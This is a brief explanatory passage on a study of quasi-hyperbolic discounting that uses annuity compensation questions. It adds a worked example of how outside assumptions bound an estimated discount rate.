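In *Axiomatization and Measurement of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Montiel Olea and Strzalecki designed a new kind of question, using what they call annuity compensations, to separate discounting from people's willingness to shift consumption between dates, which depends on the curvature of utility. In a pilot experiment, they estimated bounds on the distribution of discount factors instead of a single value for each person, and found evidence of both present bias and its opposite.

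If the menu can't change, only outside assumptions can narrow the range of possible discount rates, and reporting bounds shows how the result depends on those assumptions. If choices between single-dated rewards fix r/a at 0.51, r could still be any positive number. A questioner who assumes that a lies between 0.5 and 1 can report that r lies between 0.26 and 0.51. More answers to the same questions will not narrow that range.
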